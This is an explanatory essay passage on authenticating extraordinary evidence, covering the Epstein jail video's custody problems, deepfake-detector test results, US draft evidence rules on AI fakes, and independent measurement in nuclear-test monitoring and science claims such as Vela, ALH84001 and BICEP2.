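Investigators of atrocities often have no access to the original device. They find a video on social media, don't know who filmed it and may never be able to ask. Such videos can still matter in court. The International Criminal Court's 2017 arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, drew heavily on social media videos of killings.

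The best-known guide to this work is the Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations, which the UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2020. Under the protocol, the chain of custody starts at collection. The investigator saves the media file and its metadata, the web address, the page's code, an image of the whole page, and context such as comments and account details. The investigator also records who collected the material and when, and computes a hash. One copy goes into secure storage as evidence, while analysts use another. Investigators need to work quickly because platforms remove violent videos, and the investigator's copy may soon be the only one.

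Under the protocol, analysts verify a video's source, file and content. They look into who posted it and whether that person could have been at the scene, examine the metadata and look for signs of editing, and compare what the video shows with other evidence. They might match a minaret and a road junction to satellite images, or check the shadows against the claimed time of day.

No log can cover the time between filming and posting, so analysts have to rely on corroboration for that period. The protocol therefore suits a fisherman's video of the minister's object better than the ministry's own footage, because a government has the recorder and no good reason to start its custody record only when the file is downloaded.

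### The Epstein jail video

In July 2025 the US government published a video that it could have documented from the day of recording. Jeffrey Epstein, a financier awaiting trial on sex trafficking charges, had died in a federal jail in New York in August 2019. The city's medical examiner ruled the death a suicide, but many people suspected murder. The DOJ and FBI (2025) responded with nearly 11 hours of video from a camera in Epstein's unit. They said in a memorandum that nobody had entered any of the unit's tiers between about 10.40 p.m. and 6.30 a.m. They released an enhanced version, with adjusted contrast, colour and sharpness, and another that they called "full raw".

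A suicide in jail is far more likely than an unknown craft over a bay, so this video needed to meet a much lower standard of proof than the minister's would. People still questioned it within days, because the clock on the screen jumped from 11:58:58 p.m. to midnight. Attorney General Pam Bondi said the old recording system reset every night and always lost the same minute.

WIRED gave the 21-gigabyte file to two independent forensic experts. According to PetaPixel's *Metadata Reveals Epstein Security Video Was Edited, Wired Finds* (2025), the experts found traces of the editing program Adobe Premiere Pro and the names of two source clips. Someone had saved the file at least four times in 23 minutes on 23 May 2025. Garrett Discovery, a forensics firm, also traced the file to a Premiere project. WIRED then reported that one source clip was about 2 minutes and 53 seconds longer than the part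 used in the released video.

The experts were cautious about the metadata, which "does not prove deceptive manipulation", according to WIRED as quoted by Liddell (2025) in *Controversial video showing Jeffrey Epstein's cell door before his death was 'modified'*. Hany Farid, a digital forensics professor at Berkeley, said that the FBI might simply have needed to convert the footage. He would still have turned the file away if a lawyer had brought it to him for use in court, and he advised them to "do a direct export from the original system".

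The caution was sound, because an honest technician who converts old footage in Premiere leaves much the same traces as a dishonest one. The traces therefore barely change the odds that someone tampered with the video. If anything, someone trying to hide an edit would have had a reason to delete the metadata. But the metadata did show that the government was wrong to call the video "raw", which gave viewers reason to doubt its other statements about the video.

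In its own analysis that July, CBS News pointed out a cursor and a menu on the screen, which experts took as signs of a screen recording. The proportions of the picture changed slightly at midnight, where two clips met. The video also ran slightly fast, playing 11 hours of jail footage, less the missing minute, in 10 hours and 52 minutes.

#### What the FBI had done

The FBI gave no public explanation, but its internal papers appeared in the government's later releases of Epstein files. CBS News' *Mystery of the missing minute from Epstein jail video solved* reconstructs the events from them. An agent had obtained permission in 2024 to destroy the master copy as "no longer pertinent" to the case. Gujarat Samachar's *FBI authorised deletion of 'master copy' of Epstein cell footage* (2026) dates the approval to 25 June. Part of the reason was that FBI policy kept a case file open for as long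 as any evidence item remained.

When the Justice Department wanted the footage in 2025, the FBI used another copy, stored as two files on a recorder of the type the jail had used. On 21 May an agent played the files and recorded the screen, but the recording missed 62 seconds before midnight. Premiere couldn't read the result, so a specialist converted it with another program, joined the two parts, trimmed one and adjusted the picture's proportions. An FBI section chief called the trimmed material "padding", extra recording time that technicians routinely leave at the end of a screen capture and then remove.

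That explanation is plausible, but nobody could confirm it from the released file. The trimmed part lasted 173 seconds, nearly three times as long as the gap, and it came from the end of the clip that stopped just before midnight. As WIRED noted, the two clips might have overlapped. An outsider could reasonably wonder whether the missing minute was in the part the specialist cut. The source clips also have 22 May in their file names, while the FBI's account dates the screen recording to 21 May. The conversion may explain the difference, but a log would have shown whether it did.

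Bondi's explanation was wrong. It appears to have come from an FBI video specialist who theorised that the recorder needed time to write its files around midnight, but had been unable to test this. On 2 September a House committee released a longer version, covering 6 p.m. to 7 a.m., that included the missing minute. During that minute, a man who appears to be a staff member finishing his shift walks from the guard desk towards the exit, according to CBS News' *What the "missing minute" in the Jeffrey Epstein jail video shows*.

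The new version was more complete but harder to authenticate. Its files lacked metadata that would have helped confirm they were direct exports. It ran at 4 frames a second, compared with 29.97 in the FBI's version, and its on-screen text looked different. Experts told CBS that the export could have caused the low quality, but people who already distrusted the government would have had to accept that explanation without proof.

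A better source than the screen recording had existed since August 2019, when FBI specialists forensically extracted video from the jail's recorder and gave the inspector general, the Justice Department's internal watchdog, a disc with 11 video files. The files covered 9 p.m. to 8 a.m., according to a memorandum from the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Transfer of MCC New York SHU Video Footage* file. The inspector general returned the disc at the FBI's request on 18 July 2025, eleven days after the screen recording became public, and kept an authenticated copy. If the FBI had published the hashes of those 11 files in 2019, anyone could have checked a later release of them in minutes.

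| Doubt about the video | What later evidence indicated | Step that would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, menu and traces of Premiere in a "raw" file | The FBI had recorded a screen and joined two clips | Export directly from the recorder, and label any processed copy |
| Missing minute | The screen recording missed 62 seconds that existed elsewhere | Check the copy against the source before release |
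| 2 minutes 53 seconds trimmed | "Padding", according to the FBI | Log the cut and publish the untrimmed clip |
| Change in the picture's proportions | A specialist had adjusted them | Log the edit and release the unadjusted version too |
| No master copy to compare | The FBI had destroyed it | Keep the original and publish its hash |
| Staircase mostly out of view | The camera never covered it | None |

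The last and most serious doubt is about interpretation. According to the memorandum, the camera would have recorded anyone entering Epstein's tier from the common area. CBS compared the footage with diagrams of the unit and found that the stairs to the tier were almost entirely out of view. The camera never shows Epstein climbing them. Five video forensics experts told CBS that someone could have reached the stairs unseen. The inspector general had taken an orange shape on the stairs at about 10.40 p.m. for an officer carrying linen or inmates' clothing. Experts disputed this, and one thought it was more likely to be a person in an orange uniform.

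CBS said none of this refuted the finding of suicide, which rested on the examination of the body. The inspector general's office said nothing in the analysis changed its conclusions. But the video was weaker evidence than officials had claimed, and perfect custody would not have made it stronger on this point.

The later releases raised another custody problem. In early 2026, the Department of Justice brought its total to nearly 3.5 million pages, with more than 2,000 videos and 180,000 images in the latest batch. It warned that some items might be fake because it had included everything relevant that the public had sent to the FBI. A video from that collection is therefore official only in that the government published it, and anyone who wants to rely on it needs to know who supplied it.

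### Detection software in 2026

When the custody record is poor, people often hope that software can determine from the picture whether a video is real. The most relevant test is the August 2026 study of crisis footage by Liang and colleagues, whose human reviewers did only moderately well. The researchers also ran detection software on the same 1,830 real clips and 16,056 fakes. The fakes came from four open-source models and five commercial services, including Kling, Runway and Seedance 2.0.

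Seven of the detectors were research programs built to recognise generated images or video. Liang and colleagues measured how often a program gave a generated clip a higher suspicion score than a real one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. On earlier public tests these programs had scored between 67.6 and 98.6 per cent. On the crisis clips they averaged between 43.9 and 57.3 per cent, depending on the generator. The earlier tests used different videos, so the two sets of scores are only roughly comparable, but the new scores are close to guessing.

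The programs are even less useful to someone who has to act on a warning. The researchers set each one to wrongly flag 5 per cent of real clips. At that setting, the programs caught on average 6.7 per cent of fakes from open-source models and 4.4 per cent of those from commercial services. A warning therefore had a likelihood ratio in favour of a fake of about 1.3 for open-source models and 0.9 for commercial services, which means that real clips triggered warnings slightly more often than commercial fakes did. The best program at this setting, ForgeLens, reached ratios of about 3.7 for open-source models and 1.9 for commercial services.

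The researchers also tested ten general-purpose AI models that can analyse video, the kind people use through chatbots. The best was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. When asked simply whether a clip was real or fake, it averaged 63.4 per cent accuracy across real and generated clips, a little below the 66 per cent that the human reviewers' figures imply. Its accuracy ranged from 54.3 per cent on Seedance 2.0 to 74.5 per cent on one open-source generator.

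Two other models, Skyra and BusterX++, were trained specifically to detect generated video. Skyra's score fell to about 55 per cent when the researchers replaced the timestamps in its input with frame numbers, a change unrelated to whether a video is real. BusterX++ caught fewer than one fake in ten.

A forger can make detection harder by starting with real pictures. The specially trained models caught 70.5 per cent of fakes generated from text alone, 42.7 per cent of those that began with one real frame, and 28.3 per cent of those generated with real first and last frames. Someone faking the minister's video would probably start with a photograph of the bay.

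When Liang and colleagues put clips through a full simulation of what happens to videos as they spread on social media, the share of fakes that the specially trained models caught fell from 46.0 per cent to 1.4 per cent. At that rate, a verdict of "real" is almost no evidence that a clip is real. Even if the software never called a real clip fake, the verdict's likelihood ratio would be 1 divided by 0.986, or about 1.01.

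Software is also little help when people miss a fake. On the 633 fakes that had fooled all five human judges, Gemini scored about 55 per cent and the seven research programs averaged 47.5 per cent, slightly worse than guessing.

These results are far below what Microsoft guessed its own detectors would achieve under easier conditions. The crisis study also left out much of what a forensic examiner would use. Its clips were short and silent, and the researchers re-encoded them all the same way so that detectors couldn't rely on differences in file format. The study is therefore a fair test of detection on a clip that someone finds online, but a poor guide to what an examiner could do with the original file, the camera and the log. That gives officials making a disclosure a strong reason to release the original file and not just a copy on social media.

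### The dispute over court rules

In US federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low standard for authenticating evidence. A lawyer who offers a video needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to conclude that it is what the lawyer says it is. The jury then decides whether it is. A witness can meet this standard by saying that the video accurately shows the scene, even if the witness didn't film it. Some courts admit footage from automatic cameras without an eyewitness, though many of them ask for proof that nobody altered it. For a copy of an official record, a certificate from the record's custodian can be enough.

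Pfefferkorn argues that these rules are sufficient for AI fakes and that a stricter standard would do more harm than good. The other side can demand documents about the video's origin, cross-examine the person who vouches for it and call a forensic expert. Someone offering a fake would have trouble saying who recorded it, when and with what equipment. She also worries that jurors who have heard a lot about fakes will doubt genuine evidence. Qualified experts are few and expensive, so a rule that required one for every video would be hardest on people with little money.

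The existing rules also allow honest editing. Pfefferkorn cites a 2011 case in which the highest court of Massachusetts approved the use of a compiled video because the officer who made it described the process. By that standard, the edits to the Epstein video would not necessarily have kept it out of court. The FBI would have needed a witness to explain the screen recording, the conversion and the cuts, which it never explained to the public.

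Some parts of her argument have held up better than others. In 2020 she pointed out that many fakes were poor and easy to spot, though she expected that to change. She also thought that AI detectors would help experts, but the crisis study gives little support for that. The questions about origin and handling are still as useful as they were, because they don't depend on how good the fake looks. They work less well when an honest witness recognises a face and a voice in a fake and vouches for it, a risk she acknowledges.

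The case for a new rule rests largely on that risk. The judges and lawyers who propose changes to the federal rules have drafted a Rule 901(c) for suspected AI fakes. Under the version that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2024) considered, the party challenging a video must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable finding that AI fabricated or altered it. The party offering the video must then persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Mondaq explains that the offering party currently has to meet only the lower standard of Rule 901.

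The draft would therefore require stronger proof of authenticity only for videos that someone has given a reason to doubt. A lawyer couldn't trigger that requirement just by saying that the video might be AI-generated, which limits the liar's dividend in court. But a poor defendant may be unable to afford an expert to supply the evidence needed to trigger it, and the rule would then offer no protection against a good fake.

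The committee has been slow to act, partly because it has seen few cases. According to testimony published by the U.S. Courts (2026), the committee's reporter, the scholar who drafts its proposals, had found no reported decision that discussed a deepfake offered as evidence. This is weak evidence that such deepfakes are rare, because many trial rulings go unreported and a fake that goes undetected leads to no ruling on its authenticity. According to Purdue Global Law School, the committee thought in late 2025 that the existing rules were technically adequate but wanted a draft ready in case of a sudden surge.

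The position was roughly the same when the committee met on 7 May 2026. It had worked on deepfakes at six meetings and had prepared Rule 901(c) without approving it (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Its chair, Judge Jesse Furman (2026), said in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that it would study the problem further at its next meeting. Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* that the committee was also considering the results of a survey of nearly 1,000 judges. It scheduled a symposium for October on whether the new rules were needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Any rule it approves must still go through the Standing Committee, the Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and Congress, so courts will be using the present Rule 901 for some time.

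The committee also held back a draft Rule 707, on evidence that openly comes from AI. The rule would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. As worded in May, it would seem to cover a detector's score if a lawyer offered one without an expert. Based on the crisis study's figures, few of the programs it tested would meet the rule's reliability requirement.

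Courts can set a low bar for admitting video because the trial continues afterwards, and the other side can demand the original and question the people who handled it under oath. Viewers of a minister's press conference can't do either. In the Epstein case, members of the public found the gap and the traces of editing, but the missing minute came out only after someone with legal power had asked for records. The chairman of the House Oversight Committee issued a subpoena on 5 August 2025, and four weeks later the committee published 33,295 pages of material from the Justice Department (House Oversight Committee, *Oversight Committee Releases Epstein Records Provided by the Department of Justice*, 2025). A ministry that wants its video to be as credible as tested evidence would have to give outside examiners similar access voluntarily.

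## The case for independent measurement

Even with full access, outside examiners would depend on a single recorder that belonged to the ministry. Many scientists think an extraordinary claim should rest on several instruments, run by parties who don't answer to one another, with data that others can reanalyse. If an object really crossed the bay, a harbour radar, a passing satellite and an amateur astronomer's sky camera may have recorded it too. These scientists would want those records before spending much time on the minister's film.

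Signing and custody mostly help show that a video is authentic. Other instruments also help show what it recorded, because they detect different physical properties. Venus can look like a hovering disc on film, but it produces no echo on a harbour radar.

### Why agreement is hard to forge

A single instrument record is easier to fake than a film. A seismogram, for example, is a list of numbers showing how the ground moved at each moment, and a student could generate a convincing one in an afternoon. Many records held by different people are much harder to fake, because they have to agree with one another in the ways physics requires.

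Seismologists locate an underground explosion from the times at which its waves reach different stations. They solve for the explosion's latitude, longitude, depth and time. In principle four arrival times are enough to find these four unknowns, and each additional one provides a check on the answer. Analysts used 125 stations to locate North Korea's nuclear test of September 2017, which left about 121 checks. A few forged arrival times would not have fit the rest, and forging them all would have required tampering with instruments in dozens of countries.

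The forger would also have to get the shape of each signal right, because the rock along each path distorts the waves differently. *A multi-technology analysis of the 2017 North Korean nuclear test* (Gaebler, Ceranna and colleagues, 2019) compared the records of all six North Korean tests. The signals varied greatly between stations, but at a single station the tests of 2009, 2013 and 2016 left similar traces, with correlations between 0.7 and 0.99, where 1 means identical.

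Explosions leave other traces too. Waves in rock cross 400 kilometres in about a minute, but low-frequency sound from the 2017 test took about 24 minutes to reach Russian sensors 401 kilometres away. A second sound signal, which had travelled more than 100 kilometres above the ground, arrived 70 seconds later. Satellite radar showed that the mountain had moved, and satellite photographs showed fresh landslides. Someone faking the test would have to match all these records, far more than a film-maker has to match.

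Someone who can't forge the records might still stage the event. A balloon carrying a metal reflector shows up on both film and radar, and honest operators will agree that something was there. Agreement between instruments therefore protects better against forgery than against decoys.

### What makes two measurements independent

The ratios in the earlier odds calculation could be multiplied only because the instruments' errors were unrelated. Separate ownership makes shared errors less likely but doesn't rule them out. Two rival navies may take the time from the same navigation satellites, and two laboratories may run the same software or calibrate against the same reference sample. An observatory that hears where and when a navy saw something will search that part of its archive harder, and may find a smudge it would otherwise have ignored. Its evidence is stronger if it logged the detection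 before it heard about the navy's.

Different kinds of sensors usually share fewer weaknesses, but they can still share some. A layer of warm air over cold water bends light, which can make distant ships seem to float. It also bends radar beams, which can produce echoes from far beyond the usual range. A camera and a radar on opposite sides of a bay could therefore both be wrong because of the same weather.

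Even a small shared weakness limits what agreement can prove. Suppose three instruments would each detect a real object, and each gives a false report 1 time in 100. If their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong together 1 time in a million. Now suppose a tenth of each instrument's false reports come from weather that would fool all three. The chance of false agreement rises to about 1 in 1,000, so the combined likelihood ratio is about 1,000 instead of a million. The viewer who began at odds of one to a million ends at one to 1,000 instead of even odds. Adding forty more instruments with the same weakness would hardly change those odds.

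Publishing all the data also matters, because a failure to detect the object is evidence too. If a telescope was working, was pointing the right way and would have detected the object nine times in ten, an empty record divides the odds that the object was there by about ten. A ministry that requests data from ten observatories and publishes only the two sets that support its claim has hidden most of the evidence.

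### The nuclear test monitoring network

The International Monitoring System, run by the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), is probably the closest governments have come to this ideal. It will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories when complete, of which 307 were certified as of February (CTBTO, 2026). The stations send their data to a shared centre, which makes them available to member states (CTBTO, 2025). If a government claims to have detected a test, its rivals can therefore check the claim against the same records.

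The network has four kinds of station. The planned number of each comes from CTBTO, and the last column shows what each kind contributed to Gaebler and colleagues' analysis of the 2017 test.

| Station | Planned | What it detects | Evidence on the 2017 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Waves through the ground | Time, place, depth, size and explosive character |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound too low to hear | Clear signal 401 km away |
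| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the ocean | Not part of the analysis |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles; some stations also detect gases | Xenon a month later, of uncertain origin |

North Korea's 2013 nuclear test shows why verifying a claim can take more than one kind of measurement. On 12 February, 94 seismic and two infrasound stations detected an event close to the country's two earlier tests. According to CTBTO (2013), member states had the first data in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced the test. Those records established that there had been an explosion, but only radioactive material gives clear evidence that an explosion was nuclear, and none was detected at first. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Detection of radionuclides from the third nuclear test ban by North Korea* describes three weeks of monitoring without a significant detection.

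In April the Takasaki station in Japan, about 1,000 kilometres from the test site, picked up two forms of radioactive xenon. They decay at different rates, so their ratio can be used to estimate when they formed. It indicated nuclear fission more than 50 days earlier, and the explosion had happened 55 days before the detection. Weather models showed that the gas could have come from the test site. A reactor could also have produced the xenon under certain conditions, but CTBTO's experts knew of no such release.

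Xenon doesn't always escape from an underground test. According to CTBTO, a Canadian station detected it two weeks after the 2006 test, but no station detected it after the 2009 test, even though 61 stations recorded the explosion.

The 2017 test was much larger, and the seismic evidence for it was very strong. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, while an earthquake pushes towards some stations and pulls away from others. Gaebler and colleagues found that the outward push made up about 60 per cent of the source. A smaller event eight minutes later showed inward movement, which suggests that the cavity left by the explosion had collapsed.

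The xenon was less helpful. South Korea's nuclear safety commission reported xenon in air samples and called it relevant to the test, which news organisations took to mean that the gas had come from the explosion. Gaebler and colleagues traced the winds backwards for seven samples, and the results pointed to the Yongbyon nuclear research centre instead. A Russian station that had been out of service during the explosion detected xenon in October. A delayed leak from the test site could explain this, but the researchers could not firmly attribute it. They still call all six events nuclear tests, as most experts do, while noting that definitive proof may be missing. The size of the explosion makes up for much of this weakness, because even on the lowest estimate, a conventional explosion would have required about 160,000 tonnes of TNT under a mountain.

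That estimate is also an example of a shared error. The network's stations gave a magnitude of 6.2, which corresponds to about 400,000 tonnes of TNT. But the shape of the mountain strengthened the waves that reached distant stations, and the standard correction for distance assumes an earthquake. Allowing for both could lower the magnitude to 5.9 and the yield to 160,000 tonnes. Additional distant stations would not have revealed the problem, because they would have had the same bias.

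In May 2018, North Korean officials showed foreign journalists a map of the country's six nuclear tests. The locations on it agreed reasonably well with those that seismologists had already calculated from abroad.

### The Vela flash

In 1979 the United States had to judge a possible nuclear test mainly from one satellite's data. At 00:53 UTC on 22 September, two light sensors on the satellite, Vela 6911, recorded a double flash over the southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in the air produces a double flash because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball and then becomes transparent.

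The satellite's two sensors disagreed about the strength of the second flash. A distant explosion should look much the same to both, but something small and close to the satellite might not. In mid-1980, an expert panel convened by the US government concluded that a meteoroid had more likely hit the satellite and thrown off debris that reflected sunlight (Wright and De Geer, 2017, *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*).

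Many officials and scientists disagreed with the White House panel, according to studies published by the National Security Archive (2006). A CIA-sponsored panel had found a nuclear test likely. Documents from the National Security Archive (2016) show that a senior intelligence official called the White House study a "whitewash" influenced by "political considerations". Israel was the leading suspect, perhaps with South African help, so finding that a test had occurred would have been very awkward for Washington. Doubts about the White House panel's independence therefore added to doubts about the sensors.

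Wright and De Geer reanalysed the light signals and found a meteoroid much less likely than people had assumed. They attribute the mismatch in the signals to an ageing satellite with abnormal background readings. Their second article, *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (De Geer and Wright, 2018), examines evidence that did not come from the satellite. Some Australian sheep had iodine-131, a product of nuclear fission, in their thyroids, and they could have grazed under fallout from a small nuclear test. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so nobody can repeat the measurements on those samples.

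Underwater sounds were also recorded, but the data and the main reports on them are still classified, so De Geer and Wright had to rely on declassified letters and reports that describe them. If those descriptions are accurate, a nuclear test is the better explanation. The dispute continues partly because outside scientists can't reanalyse the recordings, which are independent evidence that might settle it.

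A similar flash today would have a better chance of corroboration. In 2026 engineers repaired an underwater listening station, giving the monitoring network full hydroacoustic coverage for the first time, according to CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*.

### ALH84001

Scientific bodies have made extraordinary claims too, and their records are usually easier to check than a military satellite's. In August 1996, David McKay of NASA and colleagues announced possible traces of ancient life in ALH84001, a 1.9-kilogram meteorite found in Antarctica, and President Clinton spoke about the discovery the same day. The rock's chemistry showed that it came from Mars, so its authenticity was hardly in question.

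McKay's team had found small globules of carbonate, a mineral that often forms in water. Alongside the globules, they had found organic molecules, magnetite crystals like those some bacteria make, and tiny shapes resembling fossil microbes. The team accepted that each feature had a possible non-biological explanation, but argued that life best explained finding all of them so close together.

This argument multiplies likelihood ratios, so it works only if the four clues are independent, which they probably aren't. Later experiments produced similar magnetite by heating iron-rich carbonate, so one hot event on Mars might explain two of the clues. Other laboratories found that much of the organic matter had entered the meteorite on Earth. Many of the supposed fossils were too small to hold the machinery of any known cell. In 2022 Andrew Steele and colleagues traced Martian organic compounds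 in the meteorite to reactions between water and rock.

Most researchers now reject the claim that the meteorite once contained life, though nobody has disproved it. They could test the claim thoroughly because NASA gave samples to other laboratories, including those of its critics.

### BICEP2

In March 2014 the team behind BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, announced that it had found a faint swirl in the polarisation (the direction of vibration) of the oldest light in the universe. Many physicists think that space expanded enormously in its first instant, a process called inflation, and that this would have produced gravitational waves that left such a swirl. The chance of random noise producing the swirl was less than one in a hundred billion. Stanford University released an authentic video of a team member bringing the news to Andrei Linde, one of the founders of inflation theory,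 at his front door, but the news was wrong.

The swirl was real, but dust in our galaxy can produce the same pattern. BICEP2 observed at a single frequency, 150 gigahertz, and telling dust from ancient light requires several frequencies. The team had estimated the dust from models because good measurements for that patch of sky weren't yet public. Early data from a newer telescope, the Keck Array, had agreed with BICEP2. But the same collaboration ran it at the same site and frequency, so the agreement could rule out a faulty detector but not dust.

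The European satellite Planck also measured at higher frequencies, where dust shines more brightly. In September 2014 its team reported that dust might account for the whole signal. The two teams then combined their data and announced in January 2015 that they had found no significant evidence of the gravitational waves.

Random noise was very unlikely to have produced the signal, but that did little to show whether inflation had. If there was even a one in ten chance of dust that bright, the likelihood ratio could not have exceeded 10, however clean the signal was. Planck's data were valuable because they came from another instrument, which could fail to confirm the claim if the first team had underestimated the dust.

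### Jezero Crater and the life-detection scale

James Green, then NASA's chief scientist, and colleagues proposed the Confidence of Life Detection scale in 2021 to help scientists report claims like McKay's without overstating them. Each of its seven levels adds a test. The table applies the levels to a finding NASA announced in September 2025.

| Level | What researchers must establish | Jezero finding |
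|---|---|---|
| 1 | A signal that life is known to produce | Yes |
| 2 | The signal isn't contamination | Largely |
| 3 | Life could produce it in that environment | Partly |
| 4 | Known non-biological sources are implausible there | No |
| 5 | There is another, independent signal of life | No |
| 6 | New observations rule out alternatives proposed since the announcement | No |
| 7 | Independent follow-up finds behaviour that life would predict | No |

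The finding came from a mudstone that the rover Perseverance drilled in Jezero Crater on Mars in July 2024. The rock has pale spots with dark rims, and the rover's instruments detected organic carbon and signs of two iron minerals, vivianite and greigite. On Earth, microbes can produce both minerals in mud as they feed on organic matter. NASA called this a "potential biosignature", meaning something that might have come from life but needs more study.

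Level 1 is the safest placement, although researchers have completed much of the work needed for levels 2 and 3. The minerals are part of the rock, so they didn't arrive with the rover, and the mud had once been wet. But heat or acid can produce these minerals without life. Joel Hurowitz and colleagues, who published the results, found no sign that the rocks had been hot or acidic, but they couldn't rule out slower chemical reactions with the organic matter at low temperatures.

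NASA's acting administrator, Sean Duffy, called the finding "the closest we have ever come to discovering life on Mars". That may be true even if the finding is only at level 1 of 7. The rover's instruments use different physical methods, but they share one vehicle and one science team, and no rival can send another rover to the same rock at short notice. Laboratories on Earth could test the drilled sample far more thoroughly, but it remains on Mars, and in January 2026 Congress declined to support NASA's existing plan to bring it back.

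### The post-detection principles

Astronomers who search for signals from other civilisations have had an agreed procedure since 1989. The latest revision, the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, is dated 1 June 2026. Under it, a discoverer should seek confirmation from several facilities and more than one organisation, using different instruments and methods. Until a signal is confirmed, the discoverer need not disclose that checks are under way, but should label any statements about it as unconfirmed. If a publicly known candidate turns out to have an earthly source, the discoverer should promptly say so.

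Once the investigators agree that the signal is real, they should tell the public, other scientists and the UN secretary-general. They should publish a peer-reviewed report with the underlying data, and preserve the data and analysis code in at least two archives in different places. Nobody should reply to the signal before international consultations.

Supporters of independent measurement would want much of this, but the principles have no legal force, and the discoverers themselves judge how much certainty is enough. The consultation on the principles was also limited. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 350 people received the August 2025 draft and 30 commented on it, whereas the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) said in its press release that the update involved more than 350 people.

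The principles don't mention deepfakes or other synthetic media, although the press release gives deepfakes as a reason for the update. Under the nearest provision, discoverers should protect their evidence with "tamper-proof records", which would help expose later changes to the data but wouldn't help anyone recognise a fake video of an astronomer announcing a discovery. The Academy plans to add best-practice guidelines. The IAF, which organises the main international space congress, listed a talk on guidelines for science and risk communication in its October 2026 programme.

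The omission may not matter much for a lasting radio signal, because other observatories could look for it themselves. A brief signal is harder to confirm. Nobody has detected the 72-second "Wow!" signal of 1977 again, so any claim about it still depends on one telescope's record.

The period while a claim is being checked is also risky. Michael Garrett, who chairs the committee behind the principles, says in *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI, deepfakes* (Cooper, 2026) that even small groups struggle to keep such discoveries secret. News of the first gravitational-wave detection leaked before publication, as did news of BLC-1, a candidate signal that turned out to be radio interference from Earth. A forger could exploit such a leak by adding invented data while the real data were still private.

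The principles would not cover the minister's object, because they exclude unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP, the official US term for UFOs) in Earth's atmosphere. Garrett set the limit at 100 kilometres above the ground, partly because the committee specialises in what lies beyond the atmosphere.

### When outsiders lack the sensors

A university can buy a seismometer, but it can't easily put up a satellite to detect missile launches. Even seismology, where outsiders are unusually well equipped, has gaps. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020. A US official gave the time as 9.18 GMT and the magnitude as about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. China denied this.

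JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) records that CTBTO first said its stations had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test that day. Eleven days later, CTBTO added that they had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at the time in question. The statements are compatible because the network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far too weak for anyone to determine their cause from its data alone.

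*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), by the German policy institute SWP, gives the case for suspicion. The US State Department estimated the blast at 10 tonnes, but if the bomb was set off in a large cavern, which muffles the shaking by a factor of perhaps 20 to 40, the true figure could be 200 to 400 tonnes. SWP thinks a yield this high strongly suggests a nuclear explosion and that the second event could have been the cavern collapsing, though it calls the evidence inconclusive. The argument is partly circular, because the high yield depends on the blast having been muffled, and the main reason to think it was is the suspicion of a secret test. CTBTO's estimated positions for the two events are also about 60 kilometres apart. If they are even roughly right, the second event wasn't the same cavern collapsing, but positions for such weak events may be badly wrong.

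Other scientists could at least examine the data. The seismologist Ben Dando told NPR (2026) that there was no strong, conclusive evidence either way. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform cross-correlation*, Kitov (2026) searched the network's records from 21 to 23 June for signals shaped like those of known events nearby. This method is more sensitive than routine processing, which looks for sudden rises above the background noise and so can miss a weak event at every station. The search found 30 events in the region, 12 of them on 22 June, mostly at times of day that suggest mining and other industry. These automatic results don't settle the accusation, and analysts have yet to review them.

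Governments control the steps that might settle the dispute over China's alleged nuclear test. The test-ban treaty provides for on-site inspections, but it can't enter into force until nine more countries ratify it, including China and the United States. According to VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, the years since the alleged test make verification even harder. SWP says that Washington could help by releasing more of its evidence, though it may have intelligence sources to protect. According to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, the State Department has also accused China of blocking CTBTO's access to seismic sensors in the country. A monitoring network is less independent if the accused country can switch off the nearest station, although a gap in the data around the time of an alleged test would itself be suspicious.

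Better instruments may eventually narrow the gap. In September 2026 the United States set off a conventional explosion underground to improve its detection of muffled nuclear tests, Singh (2026) reports in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*. Outsiders are usually worse off with objects in the sky than they were here, because the military often holds the only radar data that could explain a UAP video.

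### How long checking takes

The monitoring network located the 2013 test in about an hour but did not detect xenon until 55 days after the test. BICEP2's claim lasted ten months. Researchers were still publishing new explanations for ALH84001 after 25 years, and the Vela flash is still disputed after 47.

Some of this delay is unavoidable because xenon takes time to seep through rock. Much of the rest comes from finding out who has relevant data and persuading them to share it, which institutions can do in advance. Neutrino detectors in several countries already report to a common system designed to alert astronomers to a nearby supernova when more than one detector records a burst within about ten seconds. The detectors have separate operators, and nobody has to negotiate access to their data when a burst occurs.

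Independent measurement works for supernovae because physicists know what one should look like and which instruments will respond. Governments could prepare in the same way for an asteroid or a reactor accident like Chernobyl. Preparing for an unknown craft is harder because nobody can say beforehand which sensors should detect it.

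## The case that trust in the source decides

Hardly anyone who watches the minister's video will verify its signature, read its custody log or reanalyse the harbour's radar data. Most viewers will hear that experts made these checks and were satisfied. Anyone who distrusts the experts, or the broadcaster reporting their verdict, will doubt that report too.

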